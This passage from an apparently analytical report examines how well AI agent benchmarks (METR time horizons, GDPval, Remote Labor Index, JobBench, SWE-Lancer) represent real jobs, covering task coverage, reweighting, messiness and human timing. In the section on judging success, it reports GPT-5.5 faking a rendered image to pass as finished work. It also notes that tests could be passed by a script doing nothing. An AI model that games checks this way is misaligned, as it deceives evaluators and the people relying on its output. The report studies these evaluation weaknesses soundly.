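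| Duty, shortened | Importance | Counterpart in METR's first suite |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor equipment (supplemental) | 78 | A fragment: deciding which team should investigate an alert |
| Analyse user needs and feasibility | 77 | None apparent |
| Develop or direct testing, programming or documentation | 73 | Programming, but not directing others |
| Confer with engineers and others to design systems | 69 | None |
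| Modify software to correct errors or improve it | 69 | Yes, in debugging tasks |
| Prepare reports on a project's specifications or status | 67 | None apparent |
| Store, retrieve and manipulate data | 65 | Partly, such as converting data between formats |
| Determine performance standards | 63 | None, because METR sets the pass mark |
| Consult customers or other departments | 59 | None |
| Train users (supplemental) | 48 | None |

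This comparison is only an illustration, because it relies on METR's descriptions and published examples. Someone who classified every task might find counterparts for one or two more duties. The gap is clearest for duties that involve other people. Seven of the 17 duties consist of conferring, consulting, coordinating, supervising or training, and no task in METR's first suite required working with anyone else.

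Working with others is also an important part of a developer's job. Communicating with supervisors, colleagues and subordinates scores 81 out of 100 for importance, ranking fifth among the 41 work activities. In the same survey data, 71% of developers called working with a group or team extremely important.

Some of the missing duties come before a METR task starts. A developer has to find out what users need, decide whether it is affordable and settle how well the system has to perform. In a benchmark, the task writer has already done this, and the agent receives the result as a set of instructions and a scoring program. HCAST also includes a family of crossword puzzles, which are not on any list of developers' duties.

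METR limits its time horizons to well-specified, self-contained tasks, so none of this contradicts it. The number of missing duties also doesn't show how much of the job the suite leaves out. If developers spent most of their week modifying existing software, a suite that covered only that duty could represent most of their work.

### Why coverage is not representativeness

A benchmark can cover a category with a single task, so under the formula legal work counts as covered just as fully as computing, even though it has only a few dozen of the classified examples. Coverage also depends more on the variety of tasks than on their number, so higher coverage does not imply a better sample. Nine tasks from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, span five job families, while 300 tasks from SWE-bench span three.

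Low coverage is not necessarily a fault. A benchmark drawn at random from a company's bug reports might cover only one job family and still represent those bug reports very well. Whether that is good enough depends on what work the benchmark is meant to represent.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that assigning a task to a category shows that it is relevant to that kind of work, but not that it has the scope, context and complexity of real work. For example, finding a date in a contract and judging whether to sign it would both count as legal work.

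Using O*NET as the standard also creates problems because its task statements vary in how much they cover. In the list for software developers, one statement combines fixing bugs, moving programs to new hardware and improving their performance, so it could describe a five-minute fix or a year-long migration. Two other statements describe supervising programmers in almost the same words. If a benchmark maker gave every statement equal weight, supervision would count twice as much as all modification of existing software.

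A more serious limitation is that the ratings don't record hours. If two tasks are both rated "Daily", but one takes five minutes and the other takes five hours, the second uses 60 times as much working time. Importance ratings don't solve this, because a brief decision can be very important and an unimportant task can take hours. Monitoring equipment has the highest importance score on the developers' list but is classed as supplemental, which under O*NET's rules means that its relevance rating was below 67%.

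O*NET also describes the typical worker in an occupation, not a particular job. In its *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018), the Department of Labor said the estimates help users distinguish among occupations but do not necessarily capture all the subtle differences between jobs in different industries. For example, O*NET lists the same duties for a developer at a bank and one at a games studio.

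The O*NET data also go out of date. According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the August release updated task ratings for 205 occupations. At that rate, updating all 911 occupations takes more than four years. The O*NET update summary shows that all 923 occupations with data received some update in 2025, but this could be to any kind of data, and the sources include job advertisements as well as surveys of workers. The task list for developers still includes conferring with "data processing" managers, and it doesn't mention reviewing other people's code or working with AI coding tools. NCDA's *U.S. DOL seeks input to inform modernization efforts for CareerOneStop and O*NET* (2026) reports that the Department of Labor asked for public suggestions on modernising the database in July.

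Researchers also have to decide which part of O*NET to compare benchmarks with. Wang and colleagues count 5,806 tasks in 743 occupations that involve computer use. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), a study of which tasks workers would like agents to take over, includes only tasks that people can do on a computer and perform at least monthly. This left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. Both filters are reasonable, but the first keeps almost three times as many tasks, and the same benchmark would cover a different share of each set.

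### Reweighting results to match a workload

If a suite has the right kinds of tasks in the wrong proportions, an evaluator can correct the result without writing any new tasks. The success rate for the target population is a weighted average:

p(t) = Σ W_s p_s(t)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and s is a kind of work. p_s(t) is the agent's success rate on tasks of that kind and length, and W_s is that kind's share of the target population's tasks at that length. Σ means the sum over all kinds of work, and the shares add up to 1. Survey statisticians call this method poststratification. Pollsters use it when, for example, they have reached too few young people.

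Suppose an agent solves 70% of coding tasks and 30% of tasks that involve planning with incomplete information, where all the tasks take people two hours. On a benchmark with 80% coding tasks and 20% planning tasks, its success rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. If a company's workload is 40% coding and 60% planning, its success rate there is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%.

The 50% time horizon is therefore longer than two hours on the suite and shorter than two hours on the company's work. If both kinds of task have a slope of 0.6 and the proportions are the same at every length, the horizon is about 3 hours 45 minutes on the suite and 1 hour 35 minutes on the company's work.

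Reweighting makes the result less precise because it gives more weight to the kinds of work with few tasks. Suppose the suite has 50 two-hour tasks. Only ten are planning tasks, but after reweighting they carry 60% of the weight. With one attempt at each task, the standard error rises from about 6.5 percentage points to 9.2. The company would get the same precision from 25 tasks in the right proportions. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, so dividing them into ten kinds of work would leave about three of each.

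The weights are also hard to find, because O*NET doesn't record hours or the lengths of individual tasks. Wang and colleagues multiply employment by importance to weight work activities. This gives a rough substitute, which they say approximates relative importance, not the number of workers who do each activity. A company with time records could use them to get better weights for its own work. Someone also has to decide how to count a task that belongs to several categories, and most of the tasks in the paper belong to more than one domain.

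Even perfect weights correct only the proportions between kinds of work. If a suite's planning tasks are tidier than real planning, giving them more weight also increases the effect of that difference on the overall score.

Reweighting is impossible for a kind of work that has no tasks in the suite, because there is no success rate to put in the formula. Suppose that 30% of a workload's two-hour tasks consist of conferring with colleagues, that the suite has no such tasks, and that the agent solves 62% of everything else. Its overall success rate could be anywhere from 43%, if it always fails at conferring, to 73%, if it always succeeds. Adding more coding tasks to the suite would not narrow that range.

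## Benchmarks drawn from occupations and paid jobs

Some benchmark developers draw tasks from a list of occupations or a marketplace of paid jobs, rather than starting from tasks that current models fail. The main examples are GDPval, the Remote Labor Index, SWE-Lancer and JobBench.

### From a list of jobs to a set of tasks

To build GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, it chose the occupations with the highest total wages, leaving out those where less than 60% of the work is digital. It used a language model to classify each O*NET task as digital or not. The resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. OpenAI has published 220 of the 1,320 tasks,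 five per occupation, and its main results cover only those. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from projects that freelancers had already completed. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and removed those that did not suit a benchmark. They advertised in the remaining 43 categories and hired 358 freelancers, who supplied 550 past projects. The final set has 240 projects, including a few dozen from outside Upwork. Each has a brief, input files and the work the professional delivered. One brief is for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five short animations of their features.

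SWE-Lancer, also from OpenAI, covers only software engineering. According to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), it has over 1,400 real Upwork tasks that paid $1 million in total, or roughly $700 each on average.

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) bases its tasks on duties that workers want AI to take over. It draws on an earlier survey by Shao and colleagues, in which more than 1,500 workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they would like AI to take over each of their O*NET duties. *JobBench* covers 35 occupations with an average rating above 3, with priority given to those with the highest total wages. People with experience in each occupation sketched tasks around the duties that workers wanted to hand over, and AI tools helped expand the sketches into full tasks. Reporters, for example, wanted help checking facts against reference materials, so one task is to compare several years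 of water-quality data with government guidance. The benchmark has 130 tasks, an average of fewer than four per occupation.

The benchmarks target different kinds of work. GDPval is meant to represent well-paid digital work, the Remote Labor Index to represent freelance projects, and JobBench to represent the duties that workers would be glad to lose.

### Where selection comes back in

A sampling frame determines which occupations or categories are eligible, but someone still has to choose the tasks. For GDPval, experts chose which parts of their own work to turn into tasks. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants and looked for a history of recognition and promotion. Such people may prefer to submit interesting work over routine work. Other experts gave the tasks an average of 4.43 out of 5 for representativeness, but they rated each task separately, so thirty accounting tasks could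 all score well and still leave out most of the job.

The published tasks involve 63% of O*NET's work activities (26 of 41) but only 14% of the task statements that Patwardhan and colleagues counted (208 of 1,470). The full set of tasks presumably covers more.

OpenAI also used models to flag tasks that looked too simple, such as those that seemed to need only five minutes of work. It left out work that requires extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. A lawyer's tasks can therefore include drafting a document but not talking to the client to learn their concerns.

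Freelance marketplaces already leave out much of this work, because clients post jobs that they can describe to a stranger, and most of those need little context. Mazeika and colleagues then removed categories that require teamwork or contact with the client, along with work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Freelancers chose which projects to sell, for an average of $41 each, and had to confirm that they had the right to sell them, which would rarely be true of confidential work. Every project also needed a finished deliverable, so jobs that a client cancelled or a freelancer gave up on are missing. METR's human times similarly leave out failed attempts.

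The 240 projects came from only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues still call the set highly representative of remote knowledge work, and show that its mix of project types matches Upwork's more closely than earlier benchmarks do. But they estimated Upwork's mix by classifying the names of its categories, which gives a rare category as much weight as a common one. They acknowledge that the actual jobs are more skewed towards software.

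The researchers also excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. They thus selected for difficulty by category, but within the remaining categories they did not screen out individual projects that models could do. Excluding the easier categories could lower scores substantially. For example, if writing made up a tenth of projects and an agent that completes 15.8% of the current projects succeeded at 80% of the writing ones, it would score about 22% overall.

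For JobBench, by contrast, Li and colleagues ran several agents on each candidate task and kept the task only if the agents' attempts together satisfied more than 90% of the grading scheme. This filter removes impossible or badly written requirements, but also tasks with a substantial part that no current agent can do.

Developers also control difficulty through how they write tasks. JobBench has a main set and an easy set, each with 65 tasks covering the same occupations. The easy tasks require no web search and have fewer conflicts between sources, and scores on them are 26 to 31 points higher. Two benchmarks could therefore cover the same occupations and give very different impressions of what agents can do. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, used language models to make its experts' tasks harder. Brand and Burnham could not tell how unrepresentative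 this made the tasks.

### How success is judged

In GDPval, experts in the relevant occupation compare the agent's work with a professional's without being told which is which. The main score is the share of comparisons in which they judge the agent's work at least as good. Each comparison takes over an hour on average, and two experts agree about 71% of the time.

Work that loses to a professional's in GDPval can still be usable. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, their most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but not as good as the professional's. They rated about 29% of these deliverables bad or catastrophic. GDPval's score therefore measures how often an agent matches an expert, not how often its work is good enough to use.

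On the Remote Labor Index, three evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned project, using the professional's version as the standard. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but this is weak evidence of reliability because nearly all the work fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are more convincing. They reviewed every deliverable that evaluators had accepted, and they found no wrongful rejections in a random sample of 50 projects that they judged themselves.

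JobBench uses a language model as the judge. Each task has about 36 yes-or-no criteria, grouped into chains, and the agent earns a chain's points only if it meets every criterion in the chain. The score is the average share of points the agent earned, so a score of 45.9% does not mean that the agent completed 45.9% of the tasks.

| Benchmark | Human time | What the score measures | Best score at launch | Later score |
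|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Median 4 hours | Work at least as good as an expert's | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) | 83.0% (GPT-5.4, 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Median 11.5 hours | Projects a client would accept | 2.5% (Manus, 2025) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
| JobBench, main set | None in the main results | Average share of points | 45.9% (Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026) | |

The later GDPval score comes from Li and colleagues, and the later Remote Labor Index score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. When OpenAI introduced SWE-Lancer in 2025, the leading models could not solve most of its tasks. Newer models have come out since, so scores on all three benchmarks are probably higher now.

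The large gap between scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index partly reflects their subject matter. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, whereas the Remote Labor Index leans towards video, design and 3D modelling, which are harder for models. Test conditions also matter. Brand and Burnham suspected that the first Remote Labor Index results understated what models could do, because agents had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. Agents now get up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticises their work. These changes, rather than better models, may explain some of the rise in Remote Labor Index scores from 2.5% to 15.8%.

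Replacing the human evaluators with an automated judge would have distorted the result. The Center for AI Safety built one and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator instead of rendering it from its crude 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening that model. JobBench's criteria are more concrete, and Li and colleagues found that two language models acting as judges gave scores within 0.7 points of each other. But that check can't reveal mistakes that both models make.

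### Whether longer or better-paid tasks are harder

A time horizon is useful only if agents do worse on tasks that take people longer. On GDPval, agents do best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates stay flat or rise slightly as human time increases, so the Center for AI Safety decided against calculating time horizons from it. The Center pointed out that current models still can't do some jobs that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music, but can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours.

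The data may be too few to reveal a weak relationship between project length and success, because even the best agent succeeded on only about 38 of the 240 projects, and 16% of the projects have no recorded time. But a relationship as strong as the one METR found would probably still show. At a slope of 0.6, an agent that succeeded on 40% of two-hour projects would succeed on only about 3% of 64-hour projects.

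A better explanation may be that the mix of work changes with project length. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of short coding projects and 30% of long ones, and on 10% of short design projects and 5% of long ones. If coding makes up a fifth of the short projects and half of the long ones, and the rest are design, the overall success rate is 16% on short projects and 17.5% on long ones. The overall rate rises because more of the long projects are coding, even though the agent does worse on long projects of both kinds.

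Some projects may also be long because they contain a lot of similar work. One project requires three bathroom designs and six furniture layouts for the same apartment. An agent that can produce one good layout can probably produce six, although each additional layout takes a person more time. METR tries to avoid this by requiring each task to be one coherent piece of work.

In METR's January note, Kwa wrote that OpenAI had found no correlation between the price of a SWE-Lancer task and a model's success rate. This result is more puzzling because all SWE-Lancer tasks are in software, where METR finds that task length predicts success. Kwa thought price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and said he still did not know why it was uncorrelated with success.

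Price is an imperfect proxy for hours, since clients may pay extra for urgent work and freelancers' rates differ, but this probably doesn't explain the lack of a clear relationship between price and success among the 1,400 tasks. The Remote Labor Index provides a rough test because it records both price and hours for most projects. Their correlation is 0.785 on logarithmic scales. If price were related to success only through hours, its correlation with success would be about a fifth weaker than that of hours. For a correlation of −0.3 between hours and success to shrink to −0.05 for price, the correlation between price and hours would have to be only about 0.17.

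This does not rule out the explanation. The Remote Labor Index spans many kinds of work and prices up to $22,500, and a wide range tends to strengthen a correlation. The correlation could be much weaker among software jobs within a narrower price range. GDPval's dollar values can't resolve the question because Patwardhan and colleagues calculated them by multiplying each task's estimated hours by the occupation's median wage.

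Price might also affect the quality of the instructions. A client spending $5,000 has more reason to write a careful brief than one spending $50, and a careful brief could make up for the job's extra length. There is some evidence that detailed instructions help. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. OpenAI could test the idea on SWE-Lancer by comparing cheap and expensive jobs with equally detailed briefs. Timing engineers on a random sample of the jobs would show how well price reflects job length.

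### Job analysis and work-sample tests

Employers face a similar problem when they test job applicants. Personnel psychologists often begin with job analysis, a systematic study of what a job involves and which parts matter most. They can then design a work-sample test, in which applicants do part of the job under standard conditions. To validate the test, they check whether people who score well on it also perform well on the job.

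Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) touch on this approach in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, although they draw mainly on the sociology of work and on general theories of what test scores can show. Citing research on work-sample tests, they argue that a benchmark can directly evaluate a field of work only if its tasks come from an explicit list of what the work involves and its results come from the setting where people do that work.

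GDPval and JobBench partly meet the first condition, because they draw on O*NET, which is a product of job analysis. They don't meet the second, because their scores compare an agent's output with an expert's or with a grading scheme, and the output is never used in a workplace. To validate GDPval as a work-sample test, researchers could give ten agents with different GDPval scores the same three months of a company's accounting work and check whether the agents with higher scores had more of their work accepted.

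A test that is valid for people might not be valid for agents. Someone who can draft a good contract can usually also ask a client what the contract is for, so an employer may not need to test both skills. An agent might be excellent at drafting the contract but poor at asking the client about it.

Hua and colleagues give the example of a GDPval task in which the agent creates a tool for assessing the risk of applicants for federal grants. In their view, a good score shows that the agent can produce this kind of document from fixed instructions, but not that it can administer grants, because nobody uses the tool to review an application.

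Automatic scoring can miss even more. Hua and colleagues examined 25 tasks from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, and concluded that in 13 of them an agent could get some of the content wrong and still pass every public test. In one task, which was to archive support tickets, a script that uploaded an empty file and never accessed the ticketing system passed all 14 tests.

### What a time horizon would still need

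Starting from occupations makes a benchmark's gaps easy to see. GDPval's published tasks omit 86% of the duties on its list, and the Remote Labor Index has no projects from 41 of Upwork's categories. Researchers can also use official employment and pay figures to reweight results by occupation, which would be useful for GDPval because it has 30 tasks for every occupation, regardless of the occupation's size. But reweighting can't correct for tasks that are tidier than real work of the same length.

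The human times are also less reliable than METR's best measurements. GDPval's experts estimated how long their own tasks took, and other experts reviewed the estimates. Patwardhan and colleagues' GDPval paper gives two different averages for the published tasks, 9.5 hours and 6.7 hours. The Remote Labor Index's freelancers also reported their own hours, often in round numbers.

GDPval's tasks may also be too short for current agents. Three quarters of them take eight hours or less, while METR's time horizons for the best agents had passed 16 hours on software tasks by May 2026. The Remote Labor Index has enough long projects, but success on it varies little with project length, so a 50% time horizon would mean little.

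Random selection within the sampling frame would solve part of the problem. Mazeika and colleagues looked at 275 jobs completed by 60 randomly chosen freelancers to find out how long Upwork jobs usually take. A benchmark maker could ask for the files from a similar random sample and report how many clients refused to share them.

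## How suite tasks differ from engineers' daily work

Software engineers spend only part of their week writing code, and surveys disagree about how large that part is. *Time Warp* (2025) asked developers at Microsoft how many hours they spend on each of a long list of activities. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which reviews such surveys, puts that study's sample at 484 developers. For *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021), about 180 developers reported their time twice. The newest figures, in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), come from only 21 people.

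| Activity | Microsoft, 2025 | Working from home, 2021 | Field study, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 11% | 18–20% | 29% |
| Meetings | 12% | 8–10% | 17% |
| Debugging | 9% | | 14% |
| Running tests | | | 10% |
| Designing systems | 6% | | |
| Reviewing code | 5% | 5% | |

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. According to *Knowledge Activation*, the share of time spent coding is lowest in surveys with many narrow categories and passes 60% when researchers count debugging, refactoring and similar work as coding. Estimates for code review also vary. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites a 2013 figure of 6.4 hours a week, or 16% of a 40-hour week, about three times the share in the table.

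METR's software tasks mostly resemble writing code, debugging and testing. These activities take up 53% of an engineer's week in the smallest study, while coding and debugging take up 20% in the Microsoft survey. A perfect sample of such tasks would therefore cover between about a fifth and a half of an engineer's hours.

AI tools are also changing how engineers spend their week. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), developers reported spending less time on most activities, especially writing code, and more time only on reviewing. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a software vendor, in which review time grew several times faster than individual output. Agents may therefore be shifting engineers' time towards work that METR's suite hardly tests.

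### The size of real issues

An issue is a written report of a bug or a request for a change. A developer who has resolved an issue submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review before merging it into the main code.

Most of the issues researchers have studied are short. SWE-bench Verified has 500 issues from large open-source projects, and only three are classed as taking more than four hours. In a sample of 95 issues, METR (2026) found that the human fix changed about 17 lines on average. In another set of 18 issues from two projects, the average was over 500 lines, although the issues took maintainers only 1.3 hours each. Neither set is a random sample of engineers' work, because both contain only issues with automatic tests and METR picked the 18 by starting with the shortest.

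METR's suite has a much larger share of long tasks than engineers' daily work does. That is legitimate in itself, but the kind of work also changes with length. The shortest tasks are mostly multiple-choice questions, while many of the eight-hour ones are machine-learning research. The suite also has a gap between the shortest questions, most of which take under 15 seconds, and the HCAST tasks, most of which take over four minutes. METR warns in its March note that topic and messiness vary across the suite, so the kinds of task common at a given length can affect the results.

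### Context and the meaning of a two-hour task

Engineers spend much of their time understanding existing code. *Knowledge Activation* cites a study of 78 professionals, covering 3,148 working hours, that found they spent 58% of that time on comprehension. Someone who has worked on a project for years has already done most of this work. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that isn't in the task description and that most outside experts don't know.

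METR wants its human completion times to reflect people with relevant expertise but little context. David Rein told AXRP that timing random people off the street would not be useful, because they don't do such tasks in the real world. Even on tasks designed to need little context, METR's contractors spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port.

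To see how much context matters, Kwa and colleagues took the five issues from METR's own repository mentioned earlier and split one in two, making six tasks. They recorded how long the regular maintainers took, gave four of the tasks to outside contractors, and ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all released by early 2025, on all six. Maintainers then scored each solution as they would a pull request. A score of 1 meant they could merge it as it was, 0.75 that they could merge it despite small flaws, 0.25 that it needed minor changes first, and 0 that it needed a fundamental rewrite.

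| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Difference | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plotting step that crashes | 5 min | 81 min | 76 min | 0.875 |
| Second half of the split issue | 5 min | 69 min | 64 min | 0.85 |
| Comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 88 min | 0 |
| Missing weights in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 93 min | 0 |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The lowest ratio comes from the missing weights task, where the contractor's solution scored only 0.25, so a finished solution would have taken longer. The two tasks without contractor times took maintainers 20 minutes and nearly four hours, and all three models scored zero on both.

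The agents did much worse than expected from the maintainers' times. At the time, o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. Assuming a slope of 0.6, it should succeed on 86% of five-minute tasks but 32% of 93-minute tasks. It failed all eight attempts at adding the comments, which is surprising for a five-minute task but much less so for a 93-minute one. Kwa and colleagues concluded that time horizons may correspond better to the labour of people with little context.

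That conclusion rests on very few tasks. The contractors and agents also struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the project's tools, and one asked what DVC (a program for managing data) was. The models had that knowledge but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase. Contractor time may therefore become a worse predictor of agents' success as models get better at navigating large projects.

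An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on issues that take a newcomer two hours. If contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, an employer's own engineers would fix those issues in 7 to 24 minutes. An issue that takes those engineers two hours would take a contractor 10 to 36 hours, and at a slope of 0.6 the agent would succeed on it 8 to 20% of the time.

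However, the gap between contractors and maintainers looks more like a fixed amount of time than a multiple. Contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer on all four tasks, whether the maintainer took 5 minutes or 20, as one would expect if a contractor mainly needs an hour or so to learn how the project works. A small check on SWE-bench Verified is consistent with this. Annotators had estimated how long each issue would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. Kwa and colleagues' contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four issues estimated at under 15 minutes, but their times on two issues estimated at one to four hours were within the estimate, at between two and three hours.

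With a fixed overhead of 80 minutes, a contractor's two hours would equal about 40 minutes of a maintainer's time. Whether the gap is a fixed overhead or a multiple matters much more for recent agents. Dividing by the multiples would shrink a 16-hour horizon to between 53 minutes and 3.2 hours, while subtracting the fixed overhead would shrink it only to 14 hours 40 minutes. The true figure is probably between these, since nobody can learn enough to redesign a large system in 80 minutes.

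### Messiness

Real work also tends to have unclear goals, changing conditions and mistakes that people can't undo. Kwa and colleagues call this messiness and measured it with 16 yes-or-no factors. Several concern the environment, such as whether it changes while the agent does nothing or whether the agent has to ration something it can't replace. Others concern the goal, such as whether the scoring criteria are partly hidden and whether the agent can check its answer before submitting. Other factors cover real-time coordination, novel situations and opponents that exploit weak play.

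Two contractors and a researcher labelled each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 messiness factors, and a task's messiness score is the number of factors present. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

For each task, the researchers then compared the agents' actual success rate with the rate predicted from the task's length. Each extra point of messiness lowered success by about 8 percentage points, although messiness explained only a quarter of the variation. Near a 50% success rate and at a slope of 0.6, losing 8 points is equivalent to cutting the horizon by about 31%. If the relationship continued beyond the tested range, the horizon would be a tenth as long for tasks scoring 9 as for tasks scoring 3.

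Progress was not clearly slower on messy tasks. Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a less messy half. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves, with no sign of a plateau in the messier half.

The paper acknowledges that METR based these labels on factors it expected to make tasks harder and to matter for the models of the time. Choosing labels this way is a mild version of choosing tasks for their difficulty, and it probably exaggerates the effect of messiness. The factors may also fit older and newer models less well.

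Features that make a task messier for people can help agents. In one HCAST task, the agent searches a set of folders for a fact in a particular report. METR replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and made the question vaguer. The time humans needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly that phrase, found nothing because the file's name was slightly different, and then guessed. Without that phrase in the question, it searched more widely.

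### Whether the messier half should have been the headline

In Transformer, Nathan Witkin pointed out that no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He called these tasks the most realistic and argued that METR should have made the low success rate its main result. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

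Witkin is right that the cleaner tasks get the attention while most real work is messier. Even the messier half of the suite is clean compared with a research project. But the messy tasks also tend to be longer, so some of the low success rate is due to length. A high messiness score doesn't make a task typical of engineering. Three of the messiness factors are whether the agent faces an opponent, has to modify itself, or has to improve its own general abilities, and few software engineers deal with any of these on an ordinary day. A separate time horizon for each half would have been more informative than the combined horizon or the 30% figure.

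Witkin's larger complaint is about the human times. METR recruited contractors mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses. Only the fastest person on each task earned the bonus for speed, so Witkin thinks most contractors had a reason to work slowly. The HCAST and RE-Bench tasks averaged only about three successful human attempts each. He also cites the repository experiment as evidence that the contractors' times are far too long and therefore inflate the agents' time horizons.

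Whether METR's time horizons are too long depends on whose time they should represent. They are probably too long if the AI would replace a project's regular engineers, and METR says on its results page that its estimates are likely too high for experts doing equivalent work in their own jobs. A contractor's time is the appropriate comparison if the alternative is hiring a freelancer who has never seen the project. METR also excludes failed attempts, which partly offsets any overestimate.

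Witkin's third objection is that models may have seen some answers during training. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST families in the suite and found that 11 had public solutions. METR's later comparison with its private tasks suggests that this matters little for most models, though Claude Opus 4.6 was a large exception.

METR did not comment before the article appeared. Its closest response is a January note in which Thomas Kwa addresses criticism in general without naming Witkin. Kwa agrees that the suite differs from real work in context, clarity and messiness, and that people overstate the precision of the horizons. He also says that top engineers would be faster than the contractors, but he stands by the long-run trend.

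When a reader objected that the graph must contain some information, Witkin replied on Transformer that it should not change anyone's mind at all. He accepted that AI was improving at software engineering, but thought the errors were too large to tell how fast. This goes too far, because large errors in the human times could shift every horizon or bend the trend somewhat, but could hardly produce an increase from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3.

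### Code that passes tests but that maintainers would not merge

Even when a task comes from a real project, a benchmark usually accepts any solution that passes its tests. Maintainers also want readable code, documentation and new tests. METR has run two studies of how often agents' work meets those standards.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 18 issues mentioned earlier, which had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent received the issue and a working copy of the project but not the maintainers' tests. It passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged none ready to merge.

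Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the maintainers' tests had missed. Four is a very small sample. Even if maintainers would merge half of such pull requests, they would reject all four about 6% of the time.

Work that isn't ready to merge can still be useful. METR's reviewers estimated that the four unmergeable pieces of work would take 26 minutes each to repair, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken on the average issue. But the reviewers were not the maintainers, and in the repository experiment, contractors agreed with one another much less than maintainers did when scoring the same work.

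In the second study, which METR published in March 2026, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 pull requests that agents had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each pull request, and asked them to review them as they normally would, but to overlook missing tests.

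Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also resubmitted 47 human-written changes that these projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted 68% of them. METR divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68, so that a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below their test score, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, and some broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

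METR also converted both measures into time horizons:

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon is about six times as long when success means passing tests as when it means maintainers would merge the code. These figures are less stable than METR's usual horizons because the issues span a narrow range of lengths and annotators estimated how long they would take people. The maintainer-based horizon also appears to use raw merge decisions, without adjusting for how often maintainers accept human-written code. If so, an agent needs to reach about 74% of the human merge rate to count as succeeding half the time, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

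The agents got only one attempt and no feedback, a disadvantage human contributors rarely have. METR doesn't claim the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The study therefore describes how much unaided benchmark success overstates usable work, for models now at least a year old.

Tests can also be too strict, accepting only one particular solution when others would work. OpenAI notes in a post on coding evaluations that open-source issues were written for long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the description, the merged code and the tests don't always fit together as an isolated task. Overly strict tests seem rare in SWE-bench Verified, which was screened for them. In a check of 27 issues, METR's maintainers found only one where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

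### Constant factors and changes in the trend

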